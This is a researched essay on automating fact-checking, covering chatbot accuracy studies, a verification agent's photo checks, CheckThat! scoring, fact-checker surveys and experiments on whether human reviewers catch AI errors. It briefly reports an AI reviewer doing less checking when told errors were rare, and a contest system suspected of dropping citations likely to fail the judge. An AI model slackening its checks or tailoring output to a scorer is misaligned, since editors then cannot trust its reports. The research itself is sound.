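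Chatbots do much better at looking up a single recent fact. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six of them 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories published the same day (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The top four answered 90 to 96 per cent correctly. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always extracted the right answer, and search failures caused more than 70 per cent of the errors. But the best systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 13 per cent when they had no options to choose from, and accuracy on questions in Hindi was only 79 per cent.

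The chatbots did much worse on questions that contained a subtle false premise. Models that had answered 88 to 96 per cent of the ordinary questions correctly fell to between 19 and 70 per cent, and the most vulnerable one accepted the invented fact 64 per cent of the time. This is a serious weakness for fact-checking because people who believe a false story will ask about its details as though it had happened. A verdict system should therefore turn every request into a neutral statement before it searches.

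### Eighty-two photos overnight

Mike Caulfield, a specialist in online verification who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, makes the boldest recent case for automation in *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026). He describes running a new agent, tuned on a couple of hundred examples, on 82 photos from X. It worked unattended overnight and was finishing the last photos by morning.

One post purportedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying the video game *San Andreas* as children in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy, and found that the Xbox edition was not released in North America until June 2005. It concluded the scene was fabricated. Another post showed the wrestler John Cena in a red dress. The agent traced the picture to a photograph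 from a film set, published in 2023, in which he wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. It matched a truck's taillight and a pattern on the wall in the two images.

Caulfield calls the results brilliant, and these two are impressive. An editor can check the Cena verdict in a minute by putting the two photographs side by side. Caulfield predicts that fact-checking will survive as a profession, but by the middle of 2027 all fact-checkers will be supervising AI systems that check claims in batches.

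His own description of the output is more cautious than his title: "It requires human validation, but it saves hours". The agent could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark in some AI-generated images, so he added that check by hand to a few of the results. Many of the other checks drew on old fact-checks, which people had researched.

The post is also one practitioner's test of his own tool. Caulfield read all 82 checks but did not publish how many contained a mistake, and nobody else graded them. Even if he had found none, 82 clean results would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.6 per cent. The test does show that one person can now get dozens of well-sourced drafts overnight, which supports his prediction about supervision. It is much weaker evidence for publishing those drafts unread, which he doesn't propose.

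### Half-truths and moving targets

Some claims are hard because a single label cannot describe them. AVeriTeC has a label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, meaning the selective use of facts. Usmanova and colleagues compared systems across four datasets, and the best F1 on this label was about 0.2. The scores are low partly because the label combines two situations: reliable sources disagree, or they agree but the speaker has picked the convenient part, as Osborne could have done by citing only the calendar year 2012. A system that separated the two would give readers a more useful answer than "mixed".

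A claim can also be accurate but misleading. One climate claim in the same study was that carbon dioxide levels were higher in some pre-industrial eras. The source confirmed it, but people often use the claim to suggest that today's warming is natural. The annotators had labelled it "not enough information", the model's output was "refuted", and the guidelines did not determine which label was right. A person would probably write two sentences, one confirming the fact and one explaining why the conclusion doesn't follow. To write the second, they would have to judge what the speaker meant to suggest, which may depend on the rest of the speech.

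Caulfield's agent handled one such mixture well by separating its findings. A post claimed that a back brace had caused John F. Kennedy's death, and showed a picture of him having the brace fastened. The check, including Caulfield's SynthID result, found that AI had made or edited the picture, that Kennedy did wear a brace, and that a medical review describes its role in his death as disputed. Any overall label would have hidden at least one of these findings.

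With breaking news, the right verdict can change within hours. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the war's first days and found inaccurate and conflicting verifications by Grok. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok missed some manipulated images but identified others correctly, in some cases by citing professional fact-checkers. Waiting for professional fact-checkers to publish doesn't always help. When Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims, several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published on the subject. An automatic verdict on breaking news therefore needs a visible timestamp and a scheduled recheck, and "unconfirmed" will often be the only correct answer.

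Nobody can call a prediction true or false before the outcome is known, but a model may still try. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4, with web search, had to decide whether any publicly reported AI system would pass 90 per cent on a coding test by June 2025. It found scores of about 85 per cent, reasoned that progress was fast enough to make 90 "more likely than not", and answered yes, using a forecast in place of a fact. If a minister says that incomes will rise next year, a system can check whether this matches the official forecast and how accurate past forecasts were, but it should not label the claim "true".

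Experts sometimes disagree even about the present. *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI systems' news answers, has its raters label a claim "false" only if clear evidence contradicts it, and "true" otherwise, even when experts legitimately disagree. A model that called a disputed medical claim "disputed" would therefore not match the reference label, although that answer would serve readers best. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks research reports, found domain experts unreliable as labellers, so it treats the reference answer as a consensus that people or machines can overturn with stronger evidence.

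### When the professionals disagree

Accuracy scores depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Wack and Warren describe a study by Renault and colleagues in which three hired professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts on which Grok had given verdicts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time. An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and found a wider gap, with agreement of 54.5 per cent for Grok and 64.0 per cent among the fact-checkers.

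In the larger sample, the machine matched the fact-checkers' rate of agreement with one another, but this does not show that it was as good as they were, because a machine can achieve a higher rate. Suppose two fact-checkers rate a post "false" and the third rates it "true". Only one of the three pairs of fact-checkers agrees, while a machine that answers "false" agrees with two of the three people. If all 188 posts had produced either a unanimous verdict or a two-to-one split, a machine that always chose the majority verdict would have agreed with a fact-checker about 80 per cent of the time. If some posts had produced three different verdicts, the figure would be lower, but still at least 73 per cent. Grok-3, now an old model, was well short of both figures.

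The disagreement also limits what other studies can show. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 errors made by fact-checking systems, and both attributed 38 per cent of them to a mistaken or debatable reference label. This is a rough estimate, because the reviewers were language models and agreed on only 72 per cent of the cases. But it explains why the researchers treat a difference of less than five points between two systems as possible noise.

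Most published fact-checks have no second opinion. *FACTors* (Altuncu, 2025) collected 118,112 claims from 39 organisations, and 7,327 of them, about 6 per cent, overlapped with another organisation's. For the rest, the "correct" label in a test set is one organisation's decision. A newsroom that wants to know how well a system suits it should have two of its own fact-checkers independently rate a few hundred recent claims, then report the system's accuracy separately for claims the two agreed on and claims they didn't.

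### Drafting the article

A model can reach the same correct verdict as a fact-checker through different reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compared human and machine reasoning about scientific claims. All three models tested recognised most of ten recent false claims as incorrect, but GPT-5's reasoning matched the human fact-checkers' in only 65 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.7's in 28 per cent and a smaller open model's in 12 per cent. Different reasoning isn't necessarily bad. In the main test, only 19 per cent of GPT-5's reasoning matched the fact-checkers', but another 75 per cent was still grounded. Even so, an editor who agrees with a model's verdict can't assume they would approve its explanation.

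The most direct test of automatic article writing is this year's CheckThat! competition. For each of 1,158 claims, systems received the claim, the name of the person who made it, the verdict and the text of the relevant web pages, and had to write a complete fact-check with a source after each cited statement. Because the organisers supplied the verdict, the contest measured writing and citation but not the ability to find the truth.

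*UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the four measures used to score the articles. One compared the article with a human-written one. Two others, citation precision and recall, used a very small language model to decide whether the cited page supported each sentence. The fourth was the share of the supplied pages that the article cited. The winning team averaged 0.546 out of 1, with a citation precision of 0.671, which means the model rejected about a third of its citations. Galat and Rizoiu's system came second of 11, with an average of 0.484 and a citation precision of 0.299.

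The second-placed system did not use a language model to write its prose. For each page, it filled in a template with "According to", the site's name and a sentence copied from the page. When the researchers had language models write whole articles instead, scores fell by 0.026 with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.070 with a 30-billion-parameter model. Those comparisons used only 29 and 50 claims, and neither model was close to the most capable available.

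These results are better evidence about the scoring than about the writing. The judge rejected 70 per cent of the second system's citations, even though the sentences were copied from the cited pages, so many of the rejections were probably mistakes. Few people would want to read an article that is just a list of copied sentences, either. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge this, and cite human evaluations in which articles drafted by language models still fell short of those written by experts.

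The winner cited only 56 per cent of the supplied pages, while the runner-up cited nearly all of them. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winner left out citations likely to fail the check, though they have not tested this. Leaving out such citations would be a sensible policy for a newsroom as long as the software also deletes the unsupported sentences, because keeping them without their citations would make the article worse.

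Checking a citation means confirming that the link opens, that the page covers the right topic, and that the page supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that describes the Taylor series, a mathematical formula, as a finite sum. The link opens and the page is about the Taylor series, but the page defines the series as an infinite sum, so the citation fails the third step. A hurried reader may miss the error by stopping once the topic matches.

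Even the newest models add things that their sources don't contain. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a public leaderboard from October 2026 that measures how faithfully models summarise a given document. The newest models from four big American developers made unsupported additions in 6.5 to 19.2 per cent of summaries, depending on the model. A fact-check draws on several documents, which gives a model more chances to go wrong. Shorter answers on social media often have no sources to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches.

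A newsroom can reduce these errors by having the software attach the exact supporting passage to every factual sentence in a draft. A second program can then delete or flag any sentence that lacks a passage, and an editor can compare the remaining sentences with theirs. These checks will not reveal a missing fact or an unfair emphasis, which an editor has to know the evidence, and not just the draft, to catch.

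### Looking up a number

Simple statistical lookups come closest to being safe to automate. The claim "Inflation in Britain was 2.5 per cent in June 2021", for example, names a place, a measure, a period and a value. Software can fetch the figure from the statistics office's database, round it as the speaker did, and compare the two. This requires very little interpretation and no vote among news articles, and anyone who doubts the result can check the table. Full Fact and Chequeado were already building such modules in 2018.

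The best system in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest scored only 17 per cent on numerical claims, but the task was hard. The claims came from published fact-checks, and many need more than one figure or an unusual comparison. Systems also had to find the evidence among web pages. The chatbots' success at extracting answers from the right BBC story is more encouraging, although a news quiz doesn't test how well they handle official statistics.

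The software should refuse any claim that doesn't fit the pattern. It should also stop if the claim omits the time period, if the statistics office publishes more than one measure (as it does for inflation), if the figures are provisional, or if the speaker adds a cause, as in "Inflation fell because of our policies." A desk can test these rules on a few hundred old claims and count how often the software answers when it should have stopped. The published result should give the official figure and its date, since "The official rate was 2.5 per cent" is easier to check and correct than "true" alone.

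The next best candidate for automation is tracing a photograph to an earlier original, as Caulfield's agent did with the Cena picture. The evidence is again a single item that readers can inspect, though the software still has to work out which version came first and which was altered.

Osborne's sentence implies a number but doesn't state it, and it doesn't specify a time period, so the lookup software should not label it. The software could still retrieve all four income comparisons and publish them in a table with links to the official series. An editor would then decide whether they support a verdict of "half true".

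## How fact-checkers use the tools at work

Fact-checkers describe their work in much the same way, with software collecting the material and an editor deciding what it shows. The broadest evidence is in the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report*. In February 2026 the network surveyed all its members about the previous year, and 141 organisations in 71 countries replied, more than three quarters of the membership. Of the organisations that replied, 53.3 per cent had integrated AI tools into their work and another 27.7 per cent had tested some without adopting them. Only 5.1 per cent used no AI, down from 20 per cent in 2024.

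The most common use was research, at 77.4 per cent, followed by translation at 55.5 per cent. Fewer organisations used AI to make images, video or audio (37.2 per cent) or to write and edit (30.7 per cent). More organisations used AI for research than had integrated it, so at least about a quarter were researching with tools outside their regular workflow. Some of this is probably individual journalists typing questions into a chatbot. "Research" could cover anything from asking what squalene is to leaving an agent running overnight, so the survey doesn't measure how many organisations use search agents.

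Formal rules have spread along with the tools. Half the organisations (50.4 per cent) had guidelines for using AI, up from 32 per cent, and another 27 per cent were drafting them. Of the 130 organisations that answered, about 52 (40 per cent) said they tell readers when AI has played a significant part in a fact-check, 6 said they don't, and 67 said the question did not apply to them. About nine in ten of those that answered yes or no therefore said they disclose it. Most of the 67 must use AI in some way, since so few organisations use none, but they presumably don't consider their use significant. Each organisation decides for itself what counts as significant, and readers can't see what threshold it used.

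Most organisations (73 per cent) expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years. The share expecting it to take the lead fell from 12.9 per cent to 5.8 per cent (about eight organisations), although the models improved greatly during the year. Daily experience of the tools' mistakes may have lowered expectations, or a slightly different set of organisations may have replied. The wording is also ambiguous. If Caulfield is right that fact-checkers will soon supervise AI systems that check claims in batches, some editors would describe AI as leading and others as supporting.

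### From transcripts to chatbots

In an earlier study, *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 people at 29 organisations in 19 countries between October 2023 and January 2024. They separated the uses of generative AI already in place from those that people were still developing or only imagining.

Transcription was so ordinary that one participant called it "taken-for-granted". The same participant had trained a model to write Google searches, often in languages the fact-checker couldn't speak, which would otherwise take hours. Another used a program that collected the top 200 headlines from sites known for misinformation, summarised the main narratives with ChatGPT, and emailed the result every six hours. A third asked GPT-4 where a photograph had been taken and sometimes got the right answer or a useful hint. One organisation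 used a small app built on ChatGPT to check articles for misspellings and geographical errors before publication.

Using AI to draft fact-checks was still mostly an idea, and many participants were deeply uncomfortable with it. Two years later, nearly a third of the organisations in the IFCN survey used AI for writing or editing, though much of this may be polishing. Warren and colleagues interviewed ten people in mid-2024. Five of them, none a native English speaker, sometimes used chatbots to improve their prose, summarise articles or help distribute them. One had ChatGPT write scripts for video versions.

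Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, report a wider range of uses. They interviewed 29 professionals from 28 organisations operating in 41 countries. Some participants typed questions into existing chatbots, while others worked at organisations that had developed their own systems or offered the public a fact-checking chatbot. The researchers held the interviews between May and September 2025, according to a companion paper, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026). They recruited only people who already used generative AI at work and interviewed them only in English, according to that paper's appendix. The study is therefore good evidence of how fact-checkers use generative AI, but it gives little indication of how many do.

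Participants described language models as assistants in work that people lead. A public chatbot fits that description less well than an internal tool, because readers see its answers before any editor does. If the chatbot only returns articles that people have already written and checked, the main risk is that it returns one that doesn't match the question. If it composes a new answer, the organisation is publishing unreviewed text under its own name. The chatbot's source material also matters a great deal, and Rakesh Dubbudu, who runs the Indian organisation Factly, advises fact-checkers who build such tools to curate the data behind them, Poynter reports.

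Organisations' own guidelines reflect similar limits. Regina Cazzamatta of LUT University in Finland compared interviews with fact-checkers to the guidelines of 18 organisations. According to a conference report by Fengler (2026), *Fact-checking: between efficiency and control*, she found AI in use at every phase, from monitoring to distribution, and no fundamental discrepancy between the interviews and the guidelines. The guidelines call for human oversight and openness about AI, and often prohibit the automated production of content. However, the interviews show only what fact-checkers say they do, and nobody compared either source with a log of what staff had typed into ChatGPT. Guidelines that prohibit automated production also need to define it. An editor who has a model shorten a finished article is probably within the rules, but it is less clear whether a model may write a first draft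 that a person then rewrites.

### The jobs they would most like to give away

Hrckova and colleagues asked fact-checkers where they most needed help, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. They interviewed nine people at five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations in the winter of 2021–22 and picked out 13 problems that software might solve. In the spring they surveyed 24 fact-checkers in 20 European countries about these problems. Respondents rated how often each task came up, from 1 (never) to 6 (several times a day), and how difficult it was, from 1 ("No problem, I like to do it") to 5 (a big problem). The researchers then multiplied the two medians:

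importance = median frequency × median difficulty

A task that came up several times a day and had a difficulty of 4 would score 24 out of a possible 30.

Fact-checkers most needed help finding evidence, particularly in official documents, videos and statistics that are hard to search. They also wanted a better way to filter possible falsehoods than by speed of spread, and a way to find other versions of stories they had already checked. One Slovak respondent said that tracking down every page and post where an item had appeared took about half the team's time.

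Fact-checkers in Eastern Europe felt a more urgent need than those in Western Europe for a good way to search existing fact-checks, including those in other languages. False stories often reach them from the west, and one interviewee said Russian trolls route stories through countries such as Germany because Poles distrust Russian sources. Western Europeans were more interested in alerts from messaging apps and help with manipulated images.

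The formula can underrate tasks that an organisation lacks the staff to attempt, which affects small organisations most. A team too small to monitor WhatsApp would answer "never", so even if it rated the task as extremely difficult, the score would be 1 × 5, or 5 out of 30. Hrckova and colleagues noticed the effect in their results, where large organisations rated video analysis and the monitoring of messaging apps as harder than small ones did. They attribute the difference to small organisations not having the staff to attempt the work.

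The difficulty scale also mixes how well fact-checkers can do a task with how much they enjoy it. They did not rank reaching a verdict among the serious problems, perhaps partly because they like doing it. That is a good reason for developers to work on other tasks first, but it doesn't show how well a machine could reach a verdict. The ranking has probably changed since 2022, because search agents and cross-lingual matching now address several of the needs near the top.

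### What a machine has to explain

Warren and colleagues interviewed ten professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. The interviewees wanted very different amounts of explanation at different steps.

The fact-checkers were relaxed about software that finds claims. Six of them used it, and most had no interest in how it worked. A Nigerian journalist who had closely watched Full Fact's tool for live debates thought it picked out figures and superlatives such as "highest" and "lowest". The users' lack of interest makes sense for false alarms, but less sense for claims the software misses, because users never see those.

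The fact-checkers were more careful with evidence. Six of the ten had had bad experiences asking chatbots to find it. A Ukrainian journalist reported that ChatGPT had given wrong answers about public figures in her country. The fact-checkers had more success giving a chatbot a long document and asking questions about it. An American journalist said she would still open every source the machine cited to check that the information was there.

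Participants' demands were greatest at the verdict, where they wanted to see which sources the system had used, how it got from them to its conclusion, and what it was unsure about. A percentage alone didn't satisfy most of those who discussed it. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" asked the director of a Polish organisation. A colleague in the same country said that a bare score would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason, for example that a key report came from a scientist with many retracted papers. An Indian fact-checker, by contrast, found a high score reassuring when he already half suspected that an image was AI-generated.

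For George Osborne's claim about household incomes, a useful explanation would list the searches the system had run, link to the four income comparisons, and state that the verdict was uncertain because he hadn't specified a period. An editor could start work from that, but would have to redo the research if the system reported only "half true, 72 per cent confidence".

Three participants would have accepted a simple explanation even if it didn't reflect what had happened inside the model. The American journalist worried that a model might be "hallucinating the methodology". Her worry is justified, because a model's written reasoning can fail to match its verdict, as it did with the claim about Labor Day. Software can solve part of the problem by logging the search terms, the pages opened and the passages retrieved, which an editor can check without trusting the model's explanation. A log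 can't show why the model gave one passage more weight than another, so the editor has to read the passages and weigh them.

Readers need an explanation too. All ten participants talked about giving readers enough links and sources to reconstruct a check. A Polish fact-checker wanted readers to be able to follow every step, down to the page number in a database. Published explanations are still tidier than the research behind them, which another participant described as chaotic. An automatic log of everything an agent did would be complete, but few readers would get through it, so somebody has to select the important steps.

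### Why tools go unused

In the IFCN survey, 48.9 per cent of organisations named high cost as a barrier to using AI. Chatbot subscriptions are probably the smaller part of the problem. One organisation in seven had a 2025 budget of $20,000 or less. If a subscription costs $20 a month, covering five employees would cost $1,200 a year, or 6 per cent of a $20,000 budget, which is difficult but possible. A system that costs as much as ClaimBuster did, roughly $150,000, would use up the entire budget for more than seven years.

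One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants, from a company of seven people, doubted that it could afford a tool that a richer fact-checking organisation was selling. Another explained that donors pay for specific projects, so an organisation without a grant for machine learning must find the money itself or look for a partner. People with the right skills could earn far more elsewhere. Warren and colleagues' Nigerian participant had gone back to free software after no longer being able to afford a paid tool for monitoring live debates.

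Free tools have their own risks, because their owners can shut them down or start charging for them. Hrckova and colleagues' interviewees relied heavily on CrowdTangle, Meta's free service for tracking public posts. One started each morning with it, using lists of up to about 800 pages. Meta shut it down in August 2024. TweetDeck, which fact-checkers used for following Twitter, became a paid product in 2023.

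Some tools go unused because fact-checkers don't have time to learn them. Hrckova and colleagues cite an earlier Nordic study in which fact-checkers didn't know a tool existed, lacked the time or money for it, didn't understand how it worked, or couldn't fit it into their routine. About 62 per cent of the organisations in the IFCN survey have ten or fewer full-time employees, so an afternoon of training can take up a noticeable part of the week's staff time.

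Language is a barrier for 36.5 per cent of organisations. The share is probably higher among those that publish in languages other than English, because English-only organisations have little reason to name it. Wolfe and Mitra's participants reported that tools worked poorly in local African languages, and one of Hrckova and colleagues' respondents wanted a tool that could recognise dialect. Accents cause trouble even in English, as the Nigerian journalist found when transcription software failed to recognise his speech. Developers can close these gaps in training and investment. An Argentine fact-checker said that a transcription tool adapted by a local team worked very well.

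Even a good tool that fact-checkers can afford may be unsuitable for a published check if readers can't use it too. Fact-checkers in Poland, Nigeria and India told Warren and colleagues that they liked open tools partly because readers could repeat the check. "We use those tools that they can use as well," the Polish fact-checker said. If a check depends on expensive software, readers have to take the result on trust, which fact-checkers often advise against.

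This objection is weaker when the tool only leads to the evidence. If a paid agent finds the official income table, readers can open the table without the agent. The objection is much stronger when the tool's output is the evidence, as with software that detects AI-generated video. Cazzamatta's interviewees considered such detectors unreliable and found a result like "60–70% AI-generated" hard to explain to the public. The objection also applies to a free chatbot's answer, because a reader who asks the same question may get a different reply. As a remedy, the Polish participant in Warren and colleagues' study suggested that the tool give timestamps and screenshots of the suspicious moments in a video. Readers could then examine those moments themselves.

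Ethical or editorial concern was the most common barrier, at 54 per cent, up from 48.5 per cent in 2024. Part of the concern is about reputation. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants said fact-checkers have to be more cautious than almost anyone else because it is hard for them to recover from a big mistake. Some also resent that developers trained their models on journalists' work without paying for it. The director of the Polish organisation described "a sense of pride" among colleagues in not using such tools at all.

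### Principle and self-interest

Fact-checkers have an interest in the view that machines can't replace them. In 2025, 38.3 per cent of the organisations in the IFCN survey cut full-time staff. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants said the hardest part of introducing AI was presenting it to colleagues. "It won't replace us, probably," the participant said, but it would change the work tremendously. Fengler, reporting on Cazzamatta's research, notes that fact-checkers also defend their professional authority by insisting on human responsibility.

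Everyone Bozkurt and colleagues recruited already used generative AI, so a simple fear of computers doesn't explain the firm limits they set on its use. Asked about AI-written Community Notes, one participant replied that "AI alone should not decide what is true or false". Five of the 29 participants had technical jobs, such as developing tools, and the researchers noticed no difference between their views and those of the editorial staff. However, five is a small number, and these people are also paid by fact-checking organisations.

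All 38 of Wolfe and Mitra's participants considered human review of AI output non-negotiable. If they had been a random sample, this result would still be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with up to about 8 per cent of fact-checkers disagreeing. But the sample relied on volunteers and personal contacts, so the true share could be larger. The eight organisations that expect AI to take the lead are a minority with other plans, and would be worth interviewing.

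Better models could also resolve some of the participants' objections but not others. Complaints about invented sources or poor answers concern particular models, and most of the interviews took place before any of today's models were available. Some of these complaints may already be out of date, though the chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested in February 2026 still did worse in Hindi. Two of Wolfe and Mitra's participants said that 90 per cent accuracy would not be good enough. RealTiCheck's precision of 0.88 on "supported" verdicts about fresh claims falls short of that standard, but a better system could meet it. The demand that readers be able to repeat a check would apply however accurate the model was.

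A participant in Wolfe and Mitra's study saw little point in asking ChatGPT for a lead, since "it's just as quick for us to go and find it" and the staff would double-check the answer anyway. A newsroom could easily test this objection by timing 20 checks with its current tools and 20 similar ones without them, including the time spent on review. An editor who doesn't know which are which could then look for mistakes in both sets. Interviews can establish that fact-checkers believe in reviewing what a machine produces, but they can't measure how carefully anyone does it when they're busy.

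## Whether human review catches the machine's errors

Partial automation is safe only if the human reviewer notices the machine's mistakes. Researchers test this by mixing wrong answers with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones people accept. Accepting a machine's wrong answer is called over-reliance, or automation bias.

### Lay readers and wrong explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people recruited online to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a collection whose writers had tried to make them hard to check. One group saw only the claims. For each claim, the other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a paragraph in which ChatGPT gave its verdict and reasons, both, or ChatGPT's arguments for each side. ChatGPT was given the same passages, and its verdicts were right on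 78 per cent of the claims.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and reasons | 87% | 35% |
| Passages with verdict and reasons | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 74 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 73 per cent for people who read the passages, and took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had no help. Across all claims, they were also slightly less accurate than ChatGPT alone, because they corrected only about a third of its errors and overruled it on 13 per cent of the claims it had right.

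Many participants said they found the explanation convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. Participants would not have had that clue if the model had argued more consistently for the wrong answer.

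Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, compared 406 lay people with 27 journalists. Everyone rated eight news items before and after seeing a simulated AI system's ratings, two of which were deliberately wrong. The lay participants' accuracy rose from 73 to 82 per cent with the system's help, and written explanations brought their accuracy close to the journalists'. The journalists scored 88 per cent alone and 89 per cent with help, whichever version of the system they used. They were also much less likely than the lay participants to accept the two wrong ratings.

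This is only mildly encouraging for newsrooms, because just ten journalists saw the written explanations and the researchers had put the wrong ratings on clearly true or clearly false items, where people could spot them most easily. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the experiment, reports that written explanations also widened the spread of results in both groups, so an average can hide reviewers whose results the explanations made worse.

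### Passages or a second opinion

Newer experiments suggest that how well reviewers catch errors depends a good deal on what they see. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave 162 people answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about conservation. About 30 per cent were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third against an explanation from a second AI.

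Overall accuracy was similar, at 86, 83 and 81 per cent. The rates of acceptance were not. People accepted 71.5 per cent of the answers with the article, 64.7 per cent with the paragraphs and 86.5 per cent with the explanation. The two sets of figures together reveal how many errors each group missed. If *m* is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, then

acceptance − accuracy = 0.3 × (2*m* − 1)

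For the explanation group the left side is 0.865 − 0.808, or 0.057, which makes *m* about 0.6, so that group caught only about 40 per cent of the errors. The same calculation gives 74 per cent for the full article and 81 per cent for the paragraphs. People who used the paragraphs also rejected about 16 per cent of the correct answers, against 2 per cent in the explanation group. That is usually a good trade for a fact-checking desk, because putting a wrong draft in front of readers is worse than wasting some time by rejecting a correct one.

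The researchers had instructed the second AI to justify each answer, right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an impartial checker. The setup does resemble a system that justifies its own verdict. The three groups were equally confident in their judgements, so an organisation can't identify its weak reviewers by asking how confident they are.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 lay people saw an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Half the verdicts were wrong, and people chose whether to use each one or do more research. They used 73 per cent of the correct verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. Neither a justification of the verdict nor an explanation of the system's uncertainty significantly changed these rates. With either, though, people opened all the evidence only 55 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 83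 per cent when they had neither.

Even those lower figures are high compared with earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, in which people followed links to outside sources only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. Here, the evidence was on the same screen, one click away. People give a more favourable account of their own checking. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a survey of 1,503 Americans by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), about three quarters of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least sometimes.

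### Doctors, lawyers and expert raters

None of these experiments involved professional fact-checkers working to a deadline. The best evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

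Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which doctors could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases. Doctors given suggestions with errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those given error-free suggestions. If the whole gap arose in those three cases, scores on them were about 23 points lower.

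Lawyers have a strong personal reason to check AI output, since courts can fine them. Still, according to *GauntletScore*, a public database listed 2,292 court cases with AI-fabricated or suspect content by November 2026. In one, a court punished three attorneys after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool turned out to be fictitious, even though nine citations are not difficult to look up.

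The machine is sometimes right when the reviewer is wrong. In *NewsBench*, fact-checkers rechecked more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and expert raters had called true. In 60 per cent of them, the AI was right or had found a real ambiguity. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A desk that scores its software against its reviewers' decisions would count such catches as software errors. A third person should therefore settle a sample of the disagreements without knowing which verdict came from the machine.

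### Why reviewers miss errors

A proposed verdict changes what the reviewer looks for. Suppose a draft labels George Osborne's claim about household incomes "true" and cites the growth in calendar year 2012. The editor opens the table, finds the figure and approves the draft. An editor who started with the table alone would be more likely to notice the two comparisons in which income had fallen. Psychologists call the influence of a first answer anchoring, and it is a plausible reason for the radiologists' errors. The journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' study gave their own rating before they saw the machine's, which may be one reason they resisted it.

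Good prose makes errors harder to catch because readers take it as a sign of careful work. Tidier presentation can also inflate reviewers' confidence. In user tests by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026), people missed small but important errors in a long record of an AI agent's steps. A redesigned display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

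Rare errors are harder to catch because checking seems pointless after a long run of correct answers. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," said one person interviewed by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) for *Looks Fine to Me*. The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants readily noticed faults that made a test fail but often missed those that triggered no warning, and were often highly confident when they did. A fact-check that uses a real figure for the wrong period likewise triggers no warning.

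AI reviewers respond to expected error rates too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs in which 30 per cent of the figures were wrong. When told that only 3 per cent were wrong, it looked up 7.2 fewer figures on average. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but it is a warning to any desk that plans to use a second model as its reviewer.

The effect of time pressure is easier to see. Another of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing, "because I just need to get it done". *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people also defer to a machine more when its output is difficult to verify. Editors may therefore be least careful with hard-to-verify claims, where careful review is most needed.

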